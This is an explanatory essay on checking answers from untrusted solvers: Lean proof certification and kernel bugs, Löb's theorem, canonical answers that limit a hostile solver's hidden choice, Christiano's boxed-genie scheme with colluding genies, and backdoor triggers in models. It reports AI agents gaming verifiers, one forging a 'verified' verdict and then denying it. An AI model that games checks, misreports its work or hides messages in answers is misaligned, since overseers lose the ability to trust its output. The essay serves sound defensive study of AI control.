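All these methods need a precise question and a known way to recognise a correct answer. Whether scarce organs should go to the sickest patients is not a precise question, and no one knows how to recognise a correct answer to it. Mathematical questions meet both requirements, at least once someone has stated them formally, and in 2026 the methods came into use in mathematics on a very large scale.

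### What a Lean check establishes

Lean is a proof assistant, a language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, statements and proofs. Its kernel, a relatively small program, checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. The proof is a certificate, so nobody needs to trust whoever wrote it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives two examples that show how the scale of formal proofs has changed. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people roughly 20 years and is 500,000 lines long. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

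Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask before believing that a Lean check has confirmed a theorem. They are whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. Computers can settle all but the first. But even compiling can be hard. When Anthropic asked the post's author to examine the Fermat proof, the author's own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

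A statement can look right and be wrong. The Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake does little damage, because nobody can prove a false statement and the missing proof will reveal the error.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made one on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the equation with a requirement that the sum of the primes minus the even number be zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so the primes 3 and 3 passed as a solution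 for every even number from 6 upwards. With 20, for instance, 6 − 20 counts as 0. The altered statement is true, so all six kernel checks were right to accept its proof, even though it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

An expert can spot such a trick in an elementary statement by reading a few lines. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system from the company Axiom proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considered the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is reasonable evidence against honest mistakes, since a garbled definition would probably make the classification false. It would be much weaker evidence against deliberate tampering, since an adversary could choose definitions that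 make the statement easy to prove.

People can also claim more than the formal statement covers. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, applied the four questions to the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files covered.

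A formal proof doesn't have to follow the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written one. A mismatch would not count against the formal theorem, but it matters to a mathematician who hopes to learn from the written argument, because the Lean check may not have covered that argument.

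### Proofs from an untrusted source

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which set out to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, whatever the system's aims. It recommends a series of checks, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Catches gaps and honest mistakes in the theorem itself |
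| List of axioms | Catches gaps in earlier results, and extra axioms |
| Fresh check of the stored proof | Catches code that slips theorems past the kernel |
| Comparator | Guards against code that changes what the statement means or tampers with the computer |

To use comparator, the user writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. The program builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, it runs the proof through the kernel and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the user's file. This also fixes Sundance's fault, because the user, not the prover, supplies the statement.

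All of this depends on the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. So did nanoda, an independently written kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that each program lacked a different check, and the proof hid a badly formed expression where neither would detect it. The nanoda developers had already fixed their bug, but the copy used was a week old. Lean's release notes (2026) warned that the flaw in the main kernel could also defeat comparator.

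Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as evidence against independent checkers. Paulson, who works on proof assistants, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compared such checkers to a spare car towed on a trailer that breaks down along with the first. Within days, an OpenAI system found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. But Lean's August release notes describe a later flaw that nanoda shared and another that it caught. A second checker evidently helps, but the two can fail together, especially if one programmer copied the other's design.

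Lean's developers then turned to verified kernels. One of them is con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks the whole of Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematical library in about 100 seconds, and that a single command now runs a proof through five kernels. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

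Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but agents have used cruder tricks elsewhere. For example, Philipp cites a model that learned to satisfy a program verifier by inserting a false assumption, from which anything can be proved.

### What is left to trust

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a check to mean anything, and it includes more than the checker. As ammkrn points out in a guide to Lean's type checking, relying on a proof about a program requires trusting only the kernel, but expecting the compiled program to behave accordingly also requires trusting the compiler. The same applies to a verified checker, since a proof about its code covers the running program only if the compiler translated that code faithfully. Ken Thompson showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a compiler could insert a backdoor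 into the programs it compiles, including later versions of itself, without leaving a trace in their source code.

Ordinary faults can have similar effects. Lean's August release notes describe a counter in its supporting software that could overflow on a machine with enough memory, which an attacker could have used to prove a falsehood. In 1994 users discovered that some Intel Pentium chips gave about 1.3337 instead of 1.3338 when dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. Repeating the check with a different compiler and chip makes such a fault much less likely to go unnoticed. Breitner's con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, exists for this purpose.

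The last part of the trusted base is the person who reads the result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof, because of a bug outside the kernel. During Philipp's security tests, an AI agent altered the function that prints a checker's verdict so that it could print "verified" for a rejected proof. The agent then reported that it had created nothing. Even if the display is correct, the reader has to understand what the theorem states. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), calls belief in a Lean-checked result "basically an appeal to authority". That is true, but the authority is a set of programs that anyone can inspect and rerun, and the programs are the same no matter who wrote the proof.

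### Why a reasoner cannot certify itself

A proof that everything the checker accepts is true would settle the matter. Mathematicians can prove this for a simple checker. For example, the rules behind an LRAT refutation are so elementary that they can easily prove them sound using ordinary mathematics. But if the tool uses the same logic as the reasoner, the reasoner cannot prove that whatever this logic proves is true, by a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

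Let S be a consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic and can recognise its own proofs. Löb's theorem states that if S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S proves P. The argument runs as follows:

1. Assume that S proves "if S proves P, then P".
2. Gödel's method of self-reference supplies a sentence L that is equivalent, in S, to "if S proves L, then P".
3. If S proves L, it also proves "if S proves L, then P". It can confirm its own proof of L as well, so it proves "S proves L". Putting the two together, it proves P.
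4. S can carry out the reasoning of step 3 itself. It therefore proves "if S proves L, then S proves P".
5. With the assumption in step 1, this gives a proof in S of "if S proves L, then P".
6. That sentence is equivalent to L, so S proves L. It therefore proves "S proves L" and, by step 5, P.

So S can prove "if S proves P, then P" only for statements P that it proves anyway. If it could prove this for every statement, including 0 = 1, it would prove 0 = 1.

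Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a reasoner from using a tool's proofs. If the tool provides a proof of P, the reasoner can check each step and derive P by its own rules. But it has no general proof that would let it accept P after learning only that a proof exists. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) discusses the consequences for an agent that must decide whether to let a successor with the same logic act on whatever it proves. The agent cannot check those proofs in advance, because the successor has not found them yet. People are in much the same position when they leave a question to their own future reasoning.

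A reasoner can prove more by assuming more. Lean's main kernel checks the consistency proof for con-leche, which assumes that a certain version of set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's result, and it is the case P = "0 = 1" of Löb's theorem. Adding the assumption as a new axiom produces a stronger system, which cannot prove its own consistency either. Mathematicians accept set theory mainly because its axioms seem plausible and no one has found a contradiction in a century of heavy use.

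## Can correct answers be chosen to harm the person who asked?

A check can rule out wrong answers, but many questions have more than one right answer, and some may suit the user much better than others. In the thread under *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda*, Christiano raised this objection to the verified SAT solver. He thought that if an arbitrarily powerful adversary picks the satisfying assignment, the solver isn't safe to use for anything. Dai asked whether people could at least use it to break encryption.

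### When only one key fits

Suppose someone intercepts a message encrypted with AES, a widely used cipher, and knows how it begins because the sender starts every message with the same header. They can write a formula whose main variables are the 128 bits of the secret key and whose clauses require the key to turn the known opening into the intercepted text. AES encrypts blocks of 128 bits, and a wrong key turns a given block into an effectively random one, so it produces the intercepted block by chance with probability 1/2¹²⁸. There are about 2¹²⁸ wrong keys, so if the person knows only one block of the message, about one wrong key should fit. If they know two blocks, the expected number falls to 1/2¹²⁸, and almost certainly only the true key fits.

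A hostile solver can then supply the true key or nothing. If it supplies the key, the user gets the same message a friendly solver would send. That message is useful, because a solution can be hard to find even if it is the only one. Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*, showed that a fast method for formulas with exactly one solution would yield a fast randomised method for all satisfiable formulas. They took this as further support for the belief, on which cryptography depends, that some problems have unique solutions that are hard to find.

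So Christiano's remark was too sweeping. But Dai had originally defended the solver by saying that its user can verify the answers, and encryption is a safe use also because only one answer passes verification.

### Measuring the solver's choice

If N answers pass the check, the solver can convey up to log₂ N bits through which one it returns, where a bit is one choice between two equal options. This capacity is the solver's residual choice. Only one encryption key passes, so there the solver can only choose whether to answer. The formula (x or y), (not x or z), (not y or not z) has two solutions, which leaves one bit. A formula with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ solutions leaves 1,000 bits, enough to encode 125 characters of text. Users can add a bit without noticing by including a variable that appears in no clause, which doubles N.

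A correct answer can do harm by carrying a message. Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, pointed out that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis might contain an encoded threat that tricks readers into giving the proof's author more influence.

An answer can also do harm when people use it, even if nobody infers anything from it. *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2020) describes a central authority that picks the public numbers on which everybody's encryption will rely. Many choices are valid, and the authority could pick one for which it knows a trapdoor, a secret that lets it break the encryption. Something like this may have happened with a US government standard for generating random numbers. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose two of the standard's constants could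 have kept a secret that made the output predictable. Nobody could tell from the constants whether such a secret existed. The government withdrew the generator in 2014.

The number of bits an adversary controls limits how much it can raise the risk of harm. Suppose one valid answer in a million is harmful, so a valid answer drawn at random has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. If an adversary can pick any valid answer, harm is certain. If it can only pick from eight valid answers that the user drew at random, which is three bits of choice, the chance is at most eight in a million. In general, b bits of choice among randomly drawn answers multiply the chance of harm by at most 2ᵇ. This does not limit how bad the harm is, since one bit is enough to decide which of two bridges a town will build.

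### Fixing the answer in advance

The user can remove the choice by asking for a canonical answer, a correct answer that a rule singles out in advance. For a SAT problem, the user can put the variables in a fixed order, try "false" for each before "true", and move on to "true" only when the solver has supplied a refutation of "false". On the three-clause formula this goes as follows:

1. The user asks for a solution in which x is false. The solver supplies the one in which only y is true. It passes the check, so x stays false.
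2. The user asks for a solution in which x and y are both false. There is none, and the solver has to refute it. The clause (x or y) and "not x" together give y, which contradicts "not y". So y is true.
3. The user asks for a solution in which x is false, y is true and z is false. The solution from step 1 fits, so z is false.

A solver can't choose to return the other solution, with x and z true, because it would have to refute the formula with x false, which has a solution. The same refutation can be written in many ways, though, and a hostile solver could use that choice to hide a message. The user should therefore leave the refutation to a checker and read only the checker's verdict.

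Christiano's 2010 post proposed much the same procedure for finding mathematical proofs, but without refutations. He imagined a genie far more intelligent than any human that wants to destroy humanity but cares even more about its own release. The genie gives its proof to a filter, which reports only whether the proof is valid, always after exactly ten minutes so that the genie can't send a message through the timing. The user frees the genie if it succeeded, destroys it if it failed, and puts the next question to a new one. The user first asks whether there is a proof of length 1, of length 2, and so on. Once some length has succeeded, the user asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0, with 10, and so on. Together the verdicts determine the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so no genie chooses which proof the user gets. This takes about two questions per bit, but Christiano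 described a faster method that would extract a proof a trillion symbols long in about 80 questions.

A genie can't get a false "yes" past the filter, because a "yes" requires a valid proof. But it can give a false "no" undetected by withholding a proof it has found. One commenter noted that this lets the genie choose some bits. On the three-clause formula, a single false "no" at step 1 would lead the user to the solution with x and z true.

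Christiano relied on each genie's fear of destruction to prevent this. Other commenters replied that the genies might cooperate, with some accepting destruction so that the rest could steer the user to a proof that serves them all. Christiano at first answered that no genie would gain by sacrificing itself. He later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referred readers to the remarks of Dai and another commenter. When Christiano warned Dai about satisfying assignments in 2017, he had already tried and abandoned a way to make a hostile solver safe.

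Refutations repair the scheme without any assumption about what the solver wants, but they can be exponentially long, as the pigeonhole formulas show for resolution. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that no algorithm can solve all satisfiability problems with three variables per clause in less than exponential time. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler disproof followed a month later. OpenAI's algorithm counts a formula's solutions, so the record of a run that ends with a count of zero is itself a refutation, by a stronger method than resolution, and for large enough formulas it is shorter than exponential. But Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm searches exhaustively on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes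 every formula that fits in a computer.

### Leaving one solution by chance

Valiant and Vazirani's method suggests a way to restrict the solver without choosing an answer in advance. The user adds random constraints until only one solution is likely to be left. For each constraint, the user picks a random set of variables and tosses a coin to decide whether the number of true variables in the set must be even or odd. Any given solution satisfies each constraint with probability 1/2.

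Lecture notes by Trevisan (2010) give a short proof that this works if the user knows roughly how many solutions there are. Let the number be at least 2ᵏ and less than 2ᵏ⁺¹, and add k + 2 constraints. A given solution meets all of them with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺². If it does, the expected number of other solutions that meet them all is less than 2ᵏ⁺¹/2ᵏ⁺² = 1/2, so with probability at least 1/2 there are none. The chance that this solution is the only one left is therefore at least 1/2ᵏ⁺³. Two solutions can't both be the only one left, so the chance that exactly one is left is the sum of these chances over all the solutions. There are at least 2ᵏ solutions, so the sum is at least 1/8.

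Suppose a user adds 1,002 randomly drawn constraints to the formula with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ solutions. On average, 0.25 solutions survive each draw, so most draws leave none and the user has to draw again. With an honest solver, 40 draws will produce an answer more than 99% of the time. A hostile solver can falsely report that no solution survived and wait for a draw that leaves a harmful one. But the 40 draws will leave only about ten solutions in total, which reduces the solver's choice from 1,000 bits to a little over three. If one solution in a million is harmful, the chance of harm is at most about ten in a million, even if the user never checks the solver's reports that no solution survived.

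This depends on knowing the number of solutions, and counting them is at least as hard as finding one. A user who doesn't know how many there are has to try different numbers of constraints. A hostile solver can then claim that no solution satisfies the constraints until the user has removed most of them, which gives the solver back most of its choice.

A better method of isolating solutions might avoid this, but one probably doesn't exist. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues (2011), in *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?*, note that when the number of solutions is unknown, the Valiant–Vazirani method leaves exactly one with a probability of about 1/n for a formula with n variables. They prove that an efficient method could succeed more than two-thirds of the time only if, for every problem size, a reasonably small circuit could solve all satisfiability problems of that size.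 Few computer scientists expect such circuits to exist.

### Proving that an answer is canonical

Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, asked in general when an untrusted solver can prove that its answer is the canonical one. In their definition, the user has limited computing time and can toss coins, while the solver has unlimited power. The two exchange messages, and at the end the user either accepts an answer or rejects. The exchange is a pseudo-deterministic proof if every problem that has solutions also has one canonical solution s such that:

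- an honest solver can get the user to accept s with probability at least 2/3;
- whatever a dishonest solver does, the user accepts s or rejects with probability at least 2/3.

If the problem has no solution, the user must reject with probability at least 2/3, no matter what the solver does. Repeating the exchange brings all these probabilities as close to 1 as the user likes.

Goldwasser and colleagues found such a proof for the problem of matching the members of two networks so that all the friendships correspond. Suppose each network is a ring of four people who are friends only with their two neighbours. There are eight ways to match one ring to the other, so a solver that may return any of them has three bits of choice. To remove that choice, the user numbers everyone and asks for the matching that gives person 1 in one network the lowest-numbered possible partner in the other, then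 does the same for person 2, and so on. If the solver passes over a partner, it has to show that no matching includes that pair. It can do this by marking the two people and proving that the marked networks differ in structure, which the user can test with Blum and Kannan's secret shuffling.

For satisfiability there is probably no such proof with a fixed number of messages, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that one would have an unlikely consequence. Their argument applies to every possible rule for choosing the canonical solution. If such a proof existed, the user could take any two formulas, F and G, and ask for the canonical solution to "F or G". This solution satisfies at least one of the two, and a fixed convention picks the winner from those it satisfies, so a formula with no solution can never win.

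If each satisfiable formula of a given length competes with every other, at least one loses about half of its contests or more. We can put that formula on a list, set aside all the formulas that beat it, and repeat with the rest. The number of formulas left at least roughly halves each time, so a short list is enough for every satisfiable formula of that length to be on the list or beat something on it. A formula of that length that is not on the list and loses to everything on it therefore has no solution, and the record of its losses is a short certificate of that.

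With one such list for each length, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate. The polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger classes of problems, would then stop growing at its third level, but most computer scientists believe it never stops. So trying "false" first isn't the cause of the long refutations, and any other rule would probably run into the same difficulty.

The difficulty goes away if the number of messages can grow with the formula. The solver then claims that zero solutions come before the one it supplied. The sum-check protocol turns this count into a sum of a polynomial's values, which the user can test one variable at a time by asking about random points. The solver may have to do as much work as checking every assignment, which no real solver could do for 300 variables but Christiano's arbitrarily powerful adversary could. So in principle, a patient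 user could check that even that adversary had supplied the canonical solution.

### Cheaper canonical answers

Later work studied easier problems, for which proofs of this kind are practical. Goemans and colleagues studied linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are all simple sums. Suppose a town is dividing ten new ambulances between two districts, and each ambulance would answer the same number of calls in either. All 11 ways of dividing them are equally good, which leaves the solver about 3.5 bits of choice. The canonical plan gives the first district as many as possible, so the first gets x = 10 and the second gets y = 0.

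To prove that this plan is canonical, the solver changes the goal slightly, so that an ambulance in the first district counts as 1.01 instead of 1. Since x + y is at most 10, the new total 1.01x + y is at most 10.1, and only the plan x = 10, y = 0 reaches it. For a problem with d variables and constraints, the user's check takes about d² steps, while the best known method of solving the problem takes about d²·³⁷.

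The saving is larger when the task is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. For a list of a million numbers, the check takes very roughly a billion steps and the standard solution takes a trillion. Goemans and colleagues use the same method for several other problems. If there are quick proofs both when a solution exists and when none does, the solver can prove which solution comes first in order, one piece at a time, as with x, y and z above.

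Related research drops the untrusted solver and looks for randomised algorithms that return the same answer on nearly every run. *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* (2025) traces the idea to two independent origins. Gat and Goldwasser called these methods "Bellagio algorithms", while Huynh and Nordström, who were studying proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable, called them "consistent algorithms". *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems* (2025) applies the idea to finding the fewest links whose removal splits a network in two, and lists earlier work on constructing primes and on matching problems. *Pseudo-deterministic Quantum Algorithms* (2026) extends it to quantum computers, which often measure a mixture of a huge number of possible solutions and so return one at random. A user can ask two unrelated people to run such an algorithm, and if their results differ,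 one of them has probably made a mistake or tampered with the answer.

### Refusals and harmful canonical answers

Even when only one answer can pass, the solver can decline to give it, which gives it one bit of control per question. If an investigator asks a hostile solver for the keys to 100 encrypted messages, the solver can choose any subset to unlock, perhaps only those that incriminate one of two suspects. The investigator will then have true but selected evidence. The investigator could reduce the solver's control from 100 bits to one by deciding in advance to ignore all the messages unless the solver unlocks every one. But then a single honest failure would make the whole batch useless.

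The canonical answer may also be harmful in itself. Christiano mentioned the possibility that almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity, in which case it wouldn't help that nobody had chosen the cure. In the milder ambulance example, the rule prevents the solver from favouring a district but sends all ten ambulances to the first one. People can prevent such harms by changing the question, for instance to require at least four ambulances in each district, but only if they have thought of the harms and can express them as constraints.

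Someone who knows that the user always tries "false" first, and who can influence how the question is written, can also exploit the rule by arranging the variables so that the first solution is the one they want. The user can prevent this by waiting until the question is final, then randomly choosing the order of the variables and which value to try first for each.

### Solvers that pursue no goal

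An ordinary SAT solver is very different from Christiano's adversary. It receives a list of clauses with numbered variables and no information about what the variables stand for. Which solution it returns depends on the order of the clauses, its built-in search rules and sometimes a random number. It cannot single out the one bridge in ten thousand that matters to somebody, and it has no message to send. For many uses, any solution will do. For example, a programmer who uses a solver to find an input that crashes a program can start fixing the program with whichever input it returns.

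Ordinary solvers do have biases, and requiring a canonical answer doesn't remove them. In the engineering office, the rule that tries "false" first would merely replace a solver that always recommends the cheaper bridge with one that always recommends the more expensive one. To avoid both biases, the office can toss a coin for each variable before each use to decide which value to try first. On the three-clause formula, each solution then comes up half the time. This method doesn't always make all solutions equally likely, but the remaining unevenness doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. For the single clause (x or y), with x first in the order, the solution with only y true comes up half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time.

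With ordinary solvers, the more serious worry is that people will exploit or alter them. A contractor who knows how the office's solver breaks ties can phrase a tender so that ties go the contractor's way, and someone who can alter the office's copy can change how it breaks them. In both cases every answer will still pass its check. The office can protect itself against the contractor by tossing coins to break ties after the tender closes. To protect itself against an altered solver, it also has to demand proof whenever the solver reports that no solution exists, because a false report would let the solver override the coin tosses.

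## What does a good track record show when answers cannot be checked?

A pocket calculator gives an answer without proof that it is correct, and anyone who could easily check the answer would hardly need the calculator. But its owner can test it beforehand on questions with known answers and rely on that record afterwards.

Suppose a calculator's owner draws 3,000 multiplications at random, works each one out by a slow but reliable method, and finds that the calculator gets them all right. If it failed on a fraction p of such questions, the chance of 3,000 correct answers in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. So the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 0.1%. In general, n correct answers and no wrong ones give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate.

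Showing that an error rate is very low therefore takes a very long test. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the calculator would have to answer three billion questions correctly, which takes 95 years at one per second. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. The bound also holds only for questions drawn the same way as the test questions. An owner who tested the calculator on random eight-digit numbers has learned less about its accuracy on the sums that come up in a shop.

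### One error in nine billion, or one in 400

Both limits mattered with the Pentium chips that divided incorrectly. The Pentium looked up each digit of a quotient in a table with 2,048 entries, and five of those entries contained 0 where they should have contained 2. A division went wrong only if it reached one of the five. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion divisions would go wrong, and Microprocessor Report (1994) noted that this figure agreed with more than a trillion test cases. A test of 3,000 random divisions would have had about one chance in three million of revealing the fault.

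Intel estimated that the average user would meet the Pentium's division error once every 27,000 years, but this assumed that people divide random numbers. In practice, rounding often leaves a number slightly below a whole number, such as 4.999999. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) tested numbers like this by subtracting a millionth from whole numbers below 100. About one in 400 divisions of these numbers had an error of at least one part in a million, which is more than 20 million times the rate for random inputs. Testing 3,000 such divisions would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

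More thorough testing of the usual kind might not have helped. Pratt points out that engineers try to test every part of a design that a calculation can reach, but write no tests for parts they believe are unreachable, which included the five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table, whereas Intel had blamed a script that left out entries.

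### Correcting a tool without finding its faults

Once engineers understood the bug, Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler wrote a workaround. Their program recognised the risky divisors and multiplied both numbers by a suitable constant before dividing, which kept the calculation away from the bad entries. In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, Blum and Wasserman (1996) suggested building checkers and correctors into computers to protect against such errors, and a corrector can work even if nobody knows where the faults are.

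Blum had worked out the method earlier with Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, and Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, summarises it. Suppose a tool multiplies numbers modulo n, which means that it returns the remainder after dividing the product by n. With n = 100, the remainder is simply the last two digits. The user wants 37 × 58, but this may be one of the pairs on which the tool fails. So the user splits each factor into two random parts that add up to it modulo 100, say 37 = 81 + 56 and 58 = 23 + 35. The tool then multiplies each part of one factor by each part of the other:

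- 81 × 23 gives 63
- 81 × 35 gives 35
- 56 × 23 gives 88
- 56 × 35 gives 60

The four results add up to 246, so the answer is 46. This is right, since 37 × 58 = 2,146. The user needs a trusted way to add, but addition is much simpler than multiplication.

Each of the four pairs, taken by itself, is equally likely to be any pair of numbers from 0 to 99. If the tool fails on 1% of all pairs, each of the four products is wrong with probability 1%, and the sum is wrong at most 4% of the time, whichever pair the user started with. The user then repeats the procedure with fresh random splits and takes the most common answer. A majority of 11 runs is wrong only if at least six fail, which has a probability of less than two in a million.

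Asking the tool for 37 × 58 eleven times would not help, because a tool with a fault at that pair would give the same wrong answer each time. The random splits turn a fixed error at one input into occasional errors at random inputs, which a majority vote can remove.

The user still has to know that the tool fails on few pairs. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed how to test this using only addition. One test picks random numbers and checks that the tool's answers for x₁ × y and x₂ × y add up to its answer for (x₁ + x₂) × y. A tool that always returns 0 would pass this test, so a second test checks that the tool's answer for (z + 1) × y is y more than its answer for z × y. A tool that usually passes both tests is right on most inputs.

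The guarantee assumes that the faults are fixed beforehand. A hostile tool that stores earlier questions could answer correctly during the tests and incorrectly later. It could also reconstruct 37 × 58 from the parts and give wrong answers only then. The method also requires a task that can be split into random questions whose answers combine to give the original answer. Warmbrand lists several others, including the multiplication of whole numbers, matrices and polynomials, but nobody knows how to split a question about who should receive an organ in this way.

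### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is a rare input that someone has set up an otherwise working tool to mishandle. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary tax office that buys a model to pick out fraudulent returns. The model classifies 90% of random returns correctly, but for a fee, its maker tells tax evaders how to change a detail of their return, such as the way they write their address, so that the model approves it. Random tests will not reveal this, because honest taxpayers almost never make the right change by chance.

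Inspecting the model may not help either. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden triggers are provably undetectable to anyone with realistic computing power, even if they have the model's full description. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore try to remove triggers without looking for them.

Their methods extend the random splitting used for multiplication. Suppose a tool calculates taxi fares, and the user knows that the true fare is a fixed charge plus an amount per kilometre, but knows neither number. The user wants the fare for 5 km, and an attacker may have tampered with exactly that answer. So the user asks for the fares at two random distances. If the tool answers 17 euros for 7 km and 21 for 9 km, each kilometre costs 2 euros, and the fare for 5 km must be 13. The user repeats this with other distances and takes the median, so a few bad answers don't change the result.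 When the answer depends on many numbers instead of one, the user picks two random points on a line through the point of interest. The user has to choose them carefully so that each is random over the whole range.

This method removes large errors but magnifies small ones. If the tool returns 17.10 and 20.90 instead of 17 and 21, the estimate for 5 km becomes 13.30, so errors of 10 cents grow to 30. With n input numbers, errors can grow roughly n-fold. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that margin, another case of residual choice. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the margin with a second method, for cases where the true answers deviate from a straight line only by harmless random noise. That method also makes the estimates correct on average, so the attacker can no longer push a chosen answer consistently up or down.

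Another method from Goldwasser and colleagues builds a whole new model. It applies to yes/no data where the answer depends mainly on a few combinations of inputs, as it does in a shallow decision tree. The user takes only the list of combinations that matter from the suspect model, then uses independent data to work out how much each one matters. An attacker could not change the list without making the model noticeably less accurate overall, so the new model is close to one that the attacker had no part in choosing. Goldwasser and colleagues call this canonicalisation, and it does for a whole model what a canonical answer does for a single question.

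The user must again know something about the task. A tool's average accuracy is easy to test, but the user generally has to assume that the true answers lie near a straight line or have one of the other suitable forms. Without such structure, the user might ask about inputs close to the one of interest, assuming the tool is right about most of them. But an attacker who expects this can corrupt the tool's answers to all of them.

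### A game between attacker and defender

In the same year Christiano returned to the problem of tools that somebody may have turned against their user. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe a game for tools that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a working tool from some known class, and the distribution from which inputs come.
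2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second tool from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the first on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original tool with a random input or the altered tool with the trigger, and has to say which.

How hard it is to hide a wrong decision about one randomly chosen case depends on the class of tools. Suppose an office approves every application that scores above a cutoff of 50, and the attacker wants it to reject a randomly chosen applicant who scored 62. The attacker has to raise the cutoff to at least 62. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that changes 12% of all decisions, which is far too many to hide. Now suppose the office uses a list with a separate decision for each of a million applicants. The attacker can change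 one entry and leave the other 999,999 as they were, so checking those would not reveal the change.

The VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures this difference. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the tools in the class can, between them, give every possible pattern of yes and no. For cutoffs it is 1, because no cutoff approves a lower score and rejects a higher one. For the list it is a million. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

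The defender's winning strategy is to learn a copy of the tool from a sample of the tool's answers, then check whether the two agree on the given input. The sample must be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs. If the VC dimension is 10 and ε is one in a million, about 3,000 answers are enough. The copy then mispredicts at most about one in 300 random inputs, and the sample has at most a 0.3% chance of including an altered input. The defender makes several copies from fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

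Whether a defender with limited time can succeed depends on the class of programs. If the class contains all programs of moderate size, the attacker can hide a trigger so well that no fast defender does noticeably better than chance, again under cryptographic assumptions. But for small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, there is a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once.

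Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the task, while Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the task but pick the trigger at random. Some limit on the attacker is necessary, because an attacker who could choose everything could take two tools that differ on one input and make that input the trigger. The defender would then have no way to tell which tool was the original.

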